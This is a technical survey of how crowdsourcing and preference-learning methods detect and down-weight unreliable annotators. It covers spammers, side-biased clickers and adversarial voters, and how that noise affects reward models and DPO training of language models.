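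The experiment fairly tests the effect of a known amount of contamination, since the photographs, the original votes and the answer key stay the same. It also shows that the software can find the kinds of annotators it was built to find. But these artificial spammers match the models' assumptions almost perfectly. An annotator who always chooses at random has a sharpness of exactly 0, and one who favors one side looks much the same if the software randomizes which side each item appears on. Each spammer also behaves the same way from the first vote to the last.

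Real spammers might answer the first few questions carefully, slow down when they suspect a gold question, or copy one another. They might also cast far more votes than other people, since they are paid per task. We cannot learn from injected spammers how common such behavior is or how well a model would handle it. We also cannot conclude from them that an annotator term improves the original data, where the gain was 0.2 points. The test also did not include an adversarial majority, which could reverse the ranking.

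### Trust values that steer a robot

An upside-down ranking is often easy to spot, but a reversal matters more when a machine learns its goal from the votes. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, January 2026) applies the sharpness model to this problem with a method called TriTrust-PBRL. In preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL), annotators compare short clips of a robot's behavior, a neural network learns a reward from their votes, and the robot practices whatever earns the most reward. If the reward's sign were reversed, the robot would learn to do the opposite of what people wanted.

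The network computes a reward for every moment of a clip and sums these to score the clip. Each annotator has a signed trust value, which multiplies the score gap as β does. The method applies a tanh function to each trust value and divides by the largest absolute value, so the most strongly weighted annotator always has a trust of 1 or −1. It also weights each annotator's votes by their absolute trust when updating the reward. An annotator's influence therefore falls faster as their trust approaches zero than it does in the plain sharpness model. An adversarial annotator with strongly negative trust keeps their influence, but the method reverses their votes.

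The direction of the learned reward depends on the first update. All annotators start with equal trust, and the network starts by giving every clip a reward of zero, so this update is a pooled fit and the majority decides the direction. Hosseini and colleagues tested this on artificial clips with four simulated annotators, repeating each test 200 times. The reward always had the right direction with three reliable annotators and one adversarial one, and never did with one reliable and three adversarial. When the network instead started with large random rewards, the reward had the right direction only 36% of the time, even with three reliable annotators. In tests with ten annotators, the method succeeded about 99% of the time on average when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones. Many spammers could make the outcome less certain when those two groups were almost equal in size.

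They then trained simulated robots on four standard tasks: sweeping an object into a hole, opening a door, making a two-legged "cheetah" run, and making a figure walk. The first three tasks used four simulated annotators. They compared TriTrust-PBRL with three other methods. PEBBLE, which TriTrust-PBRL builds on, treats all votes alike, while RIME and MCP are designed to resist individual bad votes.

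With one adversarial annotator among the four, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded at the sweeping task about 85% of the time. RIME reached roughly half that rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. A robot trained directly on the true reward reached 100%. On the running task, TriTrust-PBRL's reward was about 800, and no other method exceeded 570. RIME and MCP do not use annotators' identities, so they could not detect that one annotator was consistently wrong. When the fourth annotator voted at random instead, all the methods learned and the differences were smaller.

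The walking task shows that an adversarial annotator can be more useful than a spammer, as the theory of Karger and colleagues implies. With two reliable annotators, two spammers and one adversarial annotator, the average reward after 500 comparisons was 533. Replacing the adversarial annotator with a third spammer lowered it to 263. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons, and each figure is an average of only five runs.

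Hosseini and colleagues also tried Crowd-BT's reversal mixture in the same reward network on the walking task. The mixture leveled off at a reward of about 850 and later dropped to roughly 700, while the complete TriTrust-PBRL held at about 950. This is weak evidence for the sharpness model, because the simulated annotators had a sharpness of 1, 0 or −1, and both models can describe such annotators exactly. Without the extra weighting by trust, the sharpness version leveled off at only 550, below the mixture. The weighting and other training details made more difference than the choice between the two error models.

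## What real spammers do: two datasets with known spammers

Testing whether real spammers click at random requires answers from people who were identified as spammers by some means other than a model of their votes.

Datasets with known spammers are scarce. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets of human answers for *Balancing Quality and Variation* and could use only two. Most of the others had no record of who the spammers were. In some, the spammers' answers were no longer available, and in three the organizers had removed just one person.

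One of the two usable collections is DICES-350, in which 123 annotators each rated the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. Quality checks marked 19 of the annotators (15%) as spammers. The other is a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their work on the platform, using a seven-point scale. Checks marked 40 of the workers (19%) as spammers. Both collections contain ratings instead of pairwise votes.

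### Three ways to score an annotator

Fleisig and colleagues scored every annotator with each of three common filters. They then removed the lowest-scoring annotators a few at a time and measured what was left after each removal.

The filter closest to the models in the previous sections is MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, assume that annotator k tries to answer a question with probability θ_k and is then always right. Otherwise the annotator picks an answer out of habit, without regard to the question:

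P(k answers a) = θ_k × (1 if a is the true answer, 0 if not) + (1 − θ_k) × ξ_k(a)

Here ξ_k(a) is the probability that k's habit produces answer a. As in BBQ, each answer is either informed or uninformed, but in MACE an informed answer is never wrong, and an uninformed one need not be a fair coin flip. EM estimates each person's habit, which can be to choose evenly among the options or to give the same answer every time. One version of MACE also builds in the spammer-versus-expert assumption through a prior that favors values of θ near 0 or 1, because Hovy and colleagues expected almost nobody to try only "a little".

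CrowdTruth measures agreement instead. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) defines an annotator's score as the product of two averages, one of their agreement with each other annotator and one of their agreement with the sum of everyone else's answers. Annotators with low scores count for less in these averages. Items on which people disagree also count for less, so an ambiguous item does little damage to anyone's score. All scores start at 1, and the method recalculates them until they converge.

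Suppose ten other people have rated an item, eight as safe and two as unsafe. Somebody who also says "safe" agrees with 80% of the others and has a similarity of 0.97 to their combined answer. If all the weights are equal, the product of these two numbers is 0.78. Somebody who says "unsafe" gets 0.2 × 0.24, or about 0.05. CrowdTruth therefore gives a high score to a spammer who always says "safe" if most items are safe, and a low score to a careful person with an unusual opinion.

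The last filter is the average of an annotator's Cohen's kappa with each of the others. Kappa corrects the agreement between two people for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement depends on how often each of the two uses each answer.

### How many spammers the filters caught

Removing annotators classifies them more accurately than removing nobody only if more than half of those removed are spammers, because every other removal is an error. On the survey, no filter achieved this at any threshold. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa did as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, with the best results at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody as the share it removed grew.

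Even the best results are modest. Four percent of 123 annotators is five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers were still in the data.

To see how filtering changed the answers, Fleisig and colleagues also compared each question's average answer among the remaining annotators with the average among everyone not marked as a spammer. On the survey, the two averages stayed close until a filter had removed about 5% of the annotators, then diverged. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth made the two averages diverge much faster than the other filters did. It also reduced the variety of answers the most, as expected of a method that rewards agreement.

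The filters did poorly because most of the spammers had scores and entropy within the normal range. Entropy measures how varied a person's answers are. It is zero for someone who always gives the same answer and highest for someone who uses all answers equally often. A minority of spammers, mainly in DICES-350, stood out because they had given nearly the same answer to everything, which made their entropy unusually low. A model that assumes spammers are more erratic than other people would not identify either group.

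The survey was an especially hard test for MACE because it asked people about their own experiences, so honest respondents had no reason to agree and there was no true answer to estimate. MACE had done much better on three collections of language tasks with right answers, where Hovy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 between θ and the share of questions a person got right. Average kappa's correlation with that share ranged from 0.13 to 0.80.

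### Fixed answers are harder to catch than random ones

Fleisig and colleagues repeated the test with simulated spammers to see which kinds of spam the filters could catch. Some spammers answered at random, and others always gave the most common answer in the dataset. All three filters caught the random spammers well. For the spammers who always gave the same answer, CrowdTruth and kappa never did better than removing nobody. MACE identified these spammers perfectly on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer. Spammers who always gave that answer matched MACE's estimate of the truth, so they appeared to be the most competent annotators.

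Fleisig and colleagues explain the failure of CrowdTruth and kappa similarly, since always giving the most popular answer produces a lot of agreement. That explanation makes sense for CrowdTruth but not for kappa. If one person always says "safe" and another says it 70% of the time, they agree on 70% of items, as chance predicts, so their kappa is 0. A fixed spammer should therefore rank near the bottom of the list wherever honest annotators agree more than chance predicts. But when two people both give the same answer every time, the formula divides zero by zero. The simulated crowd had many such pairs, and the result may depend on how the software handled them. Real spammers rarely give the same answer every time, which could be why kappa detected some of them on DICES-350.

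Hovy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that annotators who always give the same answer are generally harder to deal with than those who answer at random. They simulated 20 annotators. The good ones were right 95% of the time, and the rest either answered at random or always chose the first option. MACE handled both kinds of bad annotator.

The evidence that real spammers give fixed answers is only suggestive. It comes from two datasets, and mostly from a small group of the 19 people in one of them. The spam labels, which came from manual checks, attention tests, information such as timing, and the answers themselves, can also be wrong. A checker who looks at the answers will easily notice 350 identical ratings but may miss someone who clicks at random, particularly on questions of opinion. Fixed answers could therefore be more common among spammers who get caught than among spammers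 in general.

It is also unclear how far results about ratings apply to pairwise votes. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri et al., 2023) reports simulations of subjective tasks in which rankings from pairwise comparisons withstood spam better than majority votes on single items. Spammers who always give the same answer, in particular, should be easier to deal with in pairwise voting. Someone who rates everything as safe can agree with the majority most of the time, while someone who always clicks on the left agrees with it only half the time if the software puts each item on either side equally often.

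### Always clicking on the left

Some annotators do favor one side. Xu and colleagues flagged few people for this in the reading test, but they flagged 17 of 94 volunteers who judged which of two people in photographs was older, and 36 of 340 people who chose between universities. Half of those 36 had clicked on the same side every time, including one who chose the left in all 148 votes.

In a study of image quality, Xu and colleagues examined the votes on versions of one picture. Of the 20 annotators they flagged, 13 had never clicked on the right, and nobody had clicked only on the right. The website selected the left button by default, so accepting it was the easiest way to vote, and a different default would have produced a different kind of spammer.

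These counts don't show that fixed clicking is more common than random clicking, because the method detects only a preference for one side. It also makes mistakes. Xu and colleagues set it to accept about one false alarm in ten, and one of the people it flagged in the university data had cast a single vote.

How much harm left-clickers do to a pooled fit depends on where the items appear. Suppose they cast 30% of the votes and everybody else follows Bradley-Terry. The table gives the fitted gap between two items, A and B:

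| True lead of A over B | A on the left in 80% of votes | A on the left in 50% | A on the left in 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 1.19 | 0.74 |

When the sides are randomized, annotators who always click left only shrink the gap between the two items, as annotators who answer at random do. If an organizer tends to put the expected winner on the left, the fit will seem to confirm the expectation even when the items are equally good. If the better item appears mostly on the right, a lead of 0.3 turns into a deficit.

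Models such as BBQ offer little protection against spammers who click left when the better items are usually on the left. The spammers' votes then fit the ranking fairly well, so the model rates them as partly informed.

### FactorBT: a model with habits

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, deal with this by letting the uninformed part of a vote depend on what was on the screen. In their model, FactorBT, the chance that annotator k votes for i over j is

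P(k votes for i over j) = q_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − q_k) σ(r_k · x)

The first term is the informed vote, as in BBQ. In the second, x lists features that should not matter, such as screen position or background design. A feature is 1 if only item i has it, −1 if only item j has it, and 0 otherwise. The numbers in r_k describe how strongly each feature attracts this annotator. If they are all zero, the second term is a fair coin flip and FactorBT becomes the coin-flip mixture. If the number for "on the left" is 3, the annotator picks the left item in 95% of uninformed votes.

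This changes how much each vote counts. Suppose two items have equal scores, and an annotator is informed half the time and otherwise has this habit of clicking left. BBQ would give any vote by this person a 50% chance of being informed. FactorBT gives a vote for the left item a 34% chance and a vote for the right item a 91% chance, because the habit rarely produces a click on the right. FactorBT can therefore still learn from someone who is often careless, as long as the carelessness follows a pattern.

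Bugakova and colleagues fit all the parameters together by gradient steps, using the same imaginary item as Crowd-BT. The result depends on the starting values, so they start with less trust in annotators who always gave the same answer.

They first simulated votes from the model itself, with 100 items, 100 annotators and two irrelevant features. The estimated scores correlated at 0.92 with the true ones, and the estimates of how often annotators were informed correlated at 0.81 with the true rates. The strengths of the habits were harder to recover, with correlations of about 0.5. The paper also reports a ranking accuracy of 0.51, no better than a random order. Scores that correlate at 0.92 should put nearly 90% of pairs in the right order, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake.

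Bugakova and colleagues next added simulated left-clickers to the reading data, up to one for every real annotator. FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable, but the accuracy of the pooled fit, Crowd-BT and the other methods did not. FactorBT was also the most accurate on the original data. They take this as a sign of position bias in the original votes, but there can't have been much if Xu and colleagues' count is roughly right.

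Left-clickers probably did so much damage in the reading test because each pair always appeared the same way round, even though the pairs themselves were random. The data contain about ten votes for each of 1,424 tasks, and each text appeared in about six tasks. By chance, about one text in nine would be on the left in at least five of six tasks, and each left-clicker would favor it nearly every time. Randomizing the sides once per pair is therefore not enough. If left-clickers cast half the votes on a pair with a true gap of 1, and the better text is always on the right, the fitted gap is −0.55, whereas choosing the sides anew for every vote would give 0.47.

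The last two tests used search results. The researchers worked at Yandex, a Russian search company that also ran Toloka, the platform the annotators used. In one test, 194 people compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth page for the same query. Google should have won easily, but some annotators could recognize Yandex's design and might have favored it. As the number of added left-clickers grew, only FactorBT and the pooled fit ranked Google ahead throughout, and only FactorBT's estimate was stable.

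The other test compared Yandex's first page with Google's results for a spoiled query, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry". Half of the added spammers always clicked left and the other half always chose Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT both picked the right winner, but Crowd-BT was steadier, which Bugakova and colleagues say needs further study. The reason may be that Yandex was the better system, so the spammers who always chose it were always right. Crowd-BT would trust them because they agreed with the ranking, while FactorBT could recognize their habit and discount their correct votes.

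The example also shows that if a system always has the same design, FactorBT cannot easily distinguish a general liking for that design from a general liking for the system's results. Screen position is easier to handle because an organizer can vary it independently of quality. FactorBT also accounts only for features that the organizer has recorded and specified in the model.

Finally, FactorBT assumes that a person follows the habit equally often for easy and hard pairs. Xu and colleagues describe annotators who judge clear cases normally and click on their usual side only when they are tired or can't decide. Their model adds a constant for each annotator to the score gap, which suits such people better. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a constant of 1 in favor of the left would give the left item 73% of the votes when the two items have equal scores. An item that leads by 4 would win 99%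 of the votes when shown on the left and 95% when shown on the right.

### Who counts as a spammer

Whether a left-clicker is a spammer depends on the definition. Raykar and Yu describe an annotator of yes/no questions by two numbers. The sensitivity α is the chance of saying yes when the true answer is yes, and the specificity β is the chance of saying no when it is no. They score the annotator by

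(α + β − 1)²

A perfect annotator and one who always reports the opposite of the truth both score 1, while a spammer scores 0. Someone who always says yes has α = 1 and β = 0 and therefore scores 0, as does anyone who answers by flipping a coin, fair or loaded.

Karger and colleagues consider only an annotator's overall chance p of being right. If an annotator is equally accurate on both kinds of question, α and β both equal p, and Raykar and Yu's score becomes (2p − 1)², the annotator's contribution to Q. The two definitions differ for annotators with a fixed habit, such as always clicking left. If the better item is on the left in 80% of comparisons, this annotator is right 80% of the time and contributes 0.36 to Q, as much as an honest annotator with the same accuracy, but Raykar and Yu's score is still 0. When the sides are random, the annotator is right half the time, and both definitions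 give 0.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "spammer" for people who always give the same answer, and that their own model doesn't cover such people. They sketch a more general model in which each annotator has a separate number for bias.

Both definitions require a true answer, which an opinion survey does not have. The spammer labels in Fleisig and colleagues' two datasets instead show whether a person failed the organizers' checks. Someone can fail an attention test for an innocent reason and still give useful answers. Because of this, and because so many spammers answer like everybody else, Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using other evidence, such as how long a person spends on each question and questions with known answers.

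## The default in training from human feedback: one error rate for everyone

Every method described so far estimates which annotators to trust. Developers who train AI systems on human votes usually skip that step and apply one error rate to everyone. An influential early system assumed that 10% of answers were random, but the usual training loss today makes no allowance for random answers.

### A fixed share of random answers

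Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using human judgments. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a neural network reward function on these choices with the Bradley-Terry model. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered uniformly at random, because people keep making some errors even when one clip is far better.

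This is the coin-flip mixture with q = 0.9 for everybody:

P(vote for i over j) = 0.9 σ(s_i − s_j) + 0.05

Half of all coin flips are right, so the assumed chance of a vote for the worse clip never falls below 5%. That floor limits the damage from a mistaken vote. The table shows how many votes for the better clip it takes to balance the pull of one vote against it:

| Lead of the better clip | Pooled fit | With 10% random answers |
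|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 55 | 14 |
| 8 | about 3,000 | 19 |

In a pooled fit, one wrong vote among 100 on the same pair limits the fitted gap to 4.6, however obvious the difference is. With the 10% assumption, 5 of the 100 votes can be wrong without limiting the gap.

A fixed error rate needs no record of who voted, and it works even if every annotator votes only once. But it gives a careful annotator and a spammer the same weight. A spammer's vote against a clip whose score leads by 2 still contributes a gradient of 0.60, compared with 0.88 in a pooled fit and zero in a model that has identified the spammer.

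Christiano and colleagues report that the assumption helped in early experiments, but they give no figures. They later removed several parts of their method one at a time to measure what each contributed, but they did not remove this assumption. Those tests could not have shown its value anyway, because they used simulated votes without errors.

### Cleaning the votes instead of modeling the voters

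The standard reward-model loss comes from the plain Bradley-Terry likelihood. It has no term for random answers or for who voted, which amounts to setting q = 1 for everyone. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) multiplied this loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly the annotators preferred the chosen answer but not on who the annotators were. This raised the score on RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 91.5 to 92.7.

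Quality control happens before training instead. For this dataset, Scale AI collected three to five votes per pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three most similar votes on each pair and averaged them. They dropped the pair if those three votes spanned more than two points or if their average rounded to zero. For example, a pair with votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because its three most similar votes, −1, 2 and 3, span four points.

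*HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that, for the earlier ratings of the same answers, the vendor also removed the work of annotators it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. The vendor thus kept or dropped each annotator entirely before any model fitting. The loss then treats everyone who remains as equally reliable.

Human votes still matter where no program can check an answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no rule can verify. Two later projects collected votes on such matters. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) contains 1,350 pairs of responses by AI agents, 1,150 of them for training, with human judgments of which response was better and whether either one leaked private information. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions,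 one written with access to their personal memories and one without.

In the memory study, a reward model trained on such votes predicted new participants' preferences 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge the answers directly. Before training, the researchers discarded 151 of 972 votes for reasons such as failed attention checks, then fitted one set of weights to everyone who was left.

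### How often annotators agree

Agreement for most datasets is reported as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The first four rows use a version that counts large disagreements more heavily, so the last row is not directly comparable. The figures for the first two datasets are from before any filtering and come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

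| Dataset | Votes per pair | Kappa before filtering | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref (2024) | 4 | 0.27 | – |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 3–5 | 0.39 | – |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2025) | 3–5 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 3–5 | – | 0.89 |
| PrivacyAlign (2026) | 2.6 on average | – | 0.61 |

The high values reflect the filtering more than the annotators. Suppose five people flip coins to choose between two answers. At least three of them must agree, so keeping the three most similar votes would produce perfect agreement even though every vote is random. The same filtering also inflates agreement on a six-option scale, but by less.

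Even unfiltered agreement is a poor measure of accuracy, because it depends on how close the answers are in quality. Two annotators who follow Bradley-Terry exactly agree on 79% of pairs whose scores differ by 2, but on only 53% of pairs whose scores differ by 0.5. A dataset of comparisons between strong and weak models will therefore show more agreement than one of comparisons between two strong models, even if the same people vote on both. Annotators can also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and those who disagree may both be reporting their own preferences correctly.

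Kappa also depends on how often people use each label. In *PrivacyAlign*, annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a response leaked information and 75.8% of the time on whether it left something out. Kappa was 0.56 for the first question and 0.12 for the second. Annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as leaving something out, so two people assigning that label at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time.

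Some researchers treat annotators' rate of disagreement with a reference, such as expert opinion, as their error rate. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites a 2023 estimate of this kind, that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' votes on the chatbot test MT-Bench were wrong. But the reference can be wrong too. If the workers and the reference erred independently and equally often, 19% disagreement would mean that each was wrong only about 11% of the time.

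### Who voted on what

To estimate anyone's reliability, one has to know which votes they cast and have something to compare them with. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare two older public datasets with their own, Community Alignment, in which annotators picked the best of four answers:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
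| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Votes traceable to individual annotators | no | yes | yes |

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, released in 2022, would have been the easiest of the three to analyze because its annotators averaged nearly 1,500 comparisons each, enough to measure a person's reliability closely. However, the public data do not link votes to people. PRISM does link them, but its typical annotator made only 19 comparisons, which is too few to expose a spammer, as the BBQ example showed.

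Overlap between comparisons is harder to get with chatbot answers than with photographs or reading texts. Each photograph in the face-age test appeared in dozens of comparisons, so votes could be checked against each other. A chatbot's answer usually appears in only one, because the next prompt gets new answers. If that comparison has one vote and the two answers' scores are free to vary, the scores can fit any vote perfectly, so the organizer can't use the vote to judge the voter's reliability. The organizer needs several people to vote on the same pair, or a reward model that applies information from one prompt to another.

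In Community Alignment, multiple annotators judged the same comparison in about 11% of cases, or somewhat more. HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five votes on every pair, but they come from more than 6,400 annotators, or roughly 20 to 30 votes per person on average. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also had several votes per pair, but their organizers at first published only the combined result, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues later released the individual votes.

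### What noise costs

Gao and colleagues simulated both the votes and the true preferences to measure how noisy votes affect a trained model. An 11-billion-parameter reward model defined which of two answers was better. They trained a 770-million-parameter language model on the simulated votes using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO skips the separate reward model but uses the same logistic loss, where an answer's score reflects how much more probable training has made it. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and holding a helpful dialogue. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the original model's.

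When fewer than 30% of votes were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of votes were wrong, but it did harm at 50%.

The often-quoted loss of 30 points therefore applies only to very bad data. If all errors come from coin flips, 40% wrong votes means people flip a coin on 80% of comparisons, and 50% means they always do. We would expect the loss to steepen because the number of votes needed for the same confidence grows faster as the error rate rises. Going from 10% to 20% wrong votes multiplies that number by 1.8, while going from 30% to 40% multiplies it by 4. Christiano and colleagues' assumption corresponds to only 5% wrong votes, well within the range where extra noise does little harm.

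Gao and colleagues compared votes reversed at random with two kinds of error that are more common on close pairs. At the same overall rate, all three did similar harm. Keeping only pairs with a clear winner helped against the errors on close pairs, even though it removed over half the data. It did not help against random reversals, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The researchers identified the clear pairs with the same reward model that defined the truth, whereas a real developer would have to use an imperfect substitute.

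Real datasets allow a rougher comparison. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite tests in which reward models trained on HH-RLHF and two other early datasets scored no more than 60% on RewardBench's hard chat questions, where guessing gives 50%. The same base model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. Noise probably explains part of the gap, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers.

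### Asking the same person twice

One could also test annotators while they work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume the coin-flip mixture, with a separate q for each annotator, and compare two ways of estimating it. In the first, an expert votes on some of the annotator's pairs. In the second, the annotator sees some pairs again without being told. In both cases, the expected share of matching votes is

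½ + q × c / 2

where c describes how informative the check is. For the expert check, c is the average of (2p − 1)(2p_e − 1), where p and p_e are the chances that an attentive annotator and the expert prefer the first answer. On pairs with a gap of 0.5, c is only 0.06 even if the expert has the same preferences as the annotator. A fully attentive person then matches the expert 53% of the time and a spammer 50%, so the check can hardly tell them apart.

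Liu and colleagues used the preference probabilities in four real datasets to calculate how many votes an expert would have to check to recognize an annotator who was not fully attentive. On three of the datasets, even an ideal expert who knew those probabilities would need to check 100 to 500 votes per annotator. The researchers observe that a company that needed this much expert checking could hire the experts as annotators instead.

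For repeated pairs, c = 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that an attentive person's second answer is effectively random. If δ is 0.02, a value Liu and colleagues use in some simulations, about 60 repeated pairs are enough to distinguish q = 1 from q = 0.8 with an error rate below 5% in either direction.

People may be much less consistent than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. If attentive people can do no better, c is 0.36, and the same test would take about 1,900 repeated pairs. The sample is small, and some participants may have switched to a tie rather than to the other answer. The match rate was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones. If this difference is real, the assumption of a single δ for all pairs is wrong, and organizers should repeat pairs on which the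 annotator had a clear preference.

The formula also assumes that someone who paid attention to a pair the first time will do so again. If lapses are independent, a person with q = 0.8 pays attention both times on only 64% of repeated pairs. With δ = 0, their votes would match 82% of the time instead of the predicted 90%, and the estimate of q would be too low.

### Paying for consistency

Liu and colleagues then ask how a company should pay annotators based on these checks. In their model, attention takes effort, and each annotator chooses how much to give after seeing the contract. The company would like to pay for attention but can observe only the matching votes. Its shortfall is how much less it gains under a contract based on those votes than it would if it could observe everyone's attention.

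In the model, a company pays annotators either a bonus for passing a fixed threshold or an amount that rises steadily with the share of matches. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under the steady scheme. Raising n from 100 to 400 cuts it to about 44% of its original size under the bonus and to 25% under the steady scheme. No contract can beat the 1/n rate. The bonus does worse because annotators in the model dislike risk, so the company has to compensate them for the part of their pay that depends on luck. That part is larger under the bonus, since one chance mismatch can cost an annotator the whole amount.

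These results come from theory and simulation, so they don't yet show that real annotators would work more carefully. Paying for consistency could also reward the wrong behavior. Someone who always picks the longer answer will match their own earlier votes perfectly without reading anything. Someone who always clicks left will too, unless the software swaps the answers when it repeats a pair. The model leaves out both strategies because it assumes that inattentive people choose at random.

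### Two answers of unequal quality

ChatGPT sometimes shows ordinary users two answers and asks which they prefer. These users know what they wanted from their own question, but they have no particular reason to choose carefully. Because they write the prompts themselves, the company cannot easily give them gold questions or repeat a pair. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one known to be better than the other. If attentive users prefer the better model's answer with probability μ, user j chooses it with probability

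½ + q_j (μ − ½)

This requires only a count of how often each user chose the better model. If μ is 0.98 and two users each vote 50 times, a user with q = 0.98 should choose the better model about 48 times and a user with q = 0.2 about 30 times. An EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then how attentive each user probably is. The company trains only on votes from the more attentive users.

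The votes alone cannot separate q from μ. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 behaves exactly like one with q = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for all users, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons that experts have judged. They also assume that a user's attentiveness does not depend on the prompt.

They tested the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and coin flips made the rest. They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters by DPO, using either all the votes or only those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table gives its win rate against the untrained model for three pairs of answer-writing models:

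| μ | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the models are equally good, the method cannot identify careless users, and filtering gains nothing. A large difference in quality makes careless users easy to spot, but Cai and Li warn that very weak answers are less useful for training. A real service that relied on such a difference would also have to show its users more bad answers.

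The experiments also help check how much harm moderate noise does. In one simulated crowd, 80% of users were almost fully attentive and the rest mostly guessed, so about 9% of votes were wrong. Filtering removed most of these errors and raised the win rate by 4 points on one set of prompts and 6 on another, roughly in line with Gao and colleagues' findings. In a second crowd, attentiveness varied more smoothly and 12.5% of votes were wrong. Dropping a fifth of the users could lower that only to about 10%, yet the win rate rose by 6 points on one set of prompts and 1 on the other. Moderate noise may do more harm than Gao and colleagues found, but the results table has no error ranges, and a difference of a few points could be chance.

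All these users were simulated from the same statistical model the method assumes, so the tests cannot show how it would handle real differences in taste. A real user might read both answers carefully and often prefer the weaker model's answer because it is shorter. The method would rate that person as inattentive and could discard their votes.

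## Language-model training that weighs votes by estimated reliability

Crowd-BT's reversal mixture fits into language-model training with few changes. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) combine it with DPO and similar methods to train a model and estimate the votes' reliability at the same time. They first called the method Robust Preference Optimization, then Latent Collective Preference Optimization, and finally Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization (RE-PO).

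### Crowd-BT inside a training loop

RE-PO's likelihood is the reversal mixture:

P(k votes for i over j) = η_k p + (1 − η_k)(1 − p)

Here p is the probability, under the language model being trained, that answer i is preferred. With DPO, p is the logistic function of the score gap, so the formula is identical to Crowd-BT's.

Most chatbot answers appear in only one comparison, so RE-PO instead takes its scores from a network that has also been trained on thousands of other prompts, and checks each vote against those scores.

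For each batch of votes, training goes through three steps:

1. For each vote, compute the probability w that the annotator reported the preference faithfully, which is η_k p / (η_k p + (1 − η_k)(1 − p)), where p now refers to the answer that won the vote.
2. Adjust the language model to reduce −[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)], summed over the batch.
3. Move each annotator's η a tenth of the way toward the average w of their votes in the batch.

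Every η starts at 0.9. The table shows what happens to a vote at that value, depending on the probability the model assigned to the vote's winner. As before, "pull" means the force on the score gap.

| Model's probability for the winner | w | Pull in RE-PO | Pull in plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

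The votes to which the model assigns the lowest probability have the strongest pull on training in plain DPO, but almost none in RE-PO. The pull in RE-PO is w − p, which stays positive as long as the annotator's η is above one half, so the method nearly ignores a suspicious vote but doesn't reverse it. Cao and colleagues write that a very low w turns training toward the answer that lost the vote, but under their own formulas this happens only when η drops below one half.

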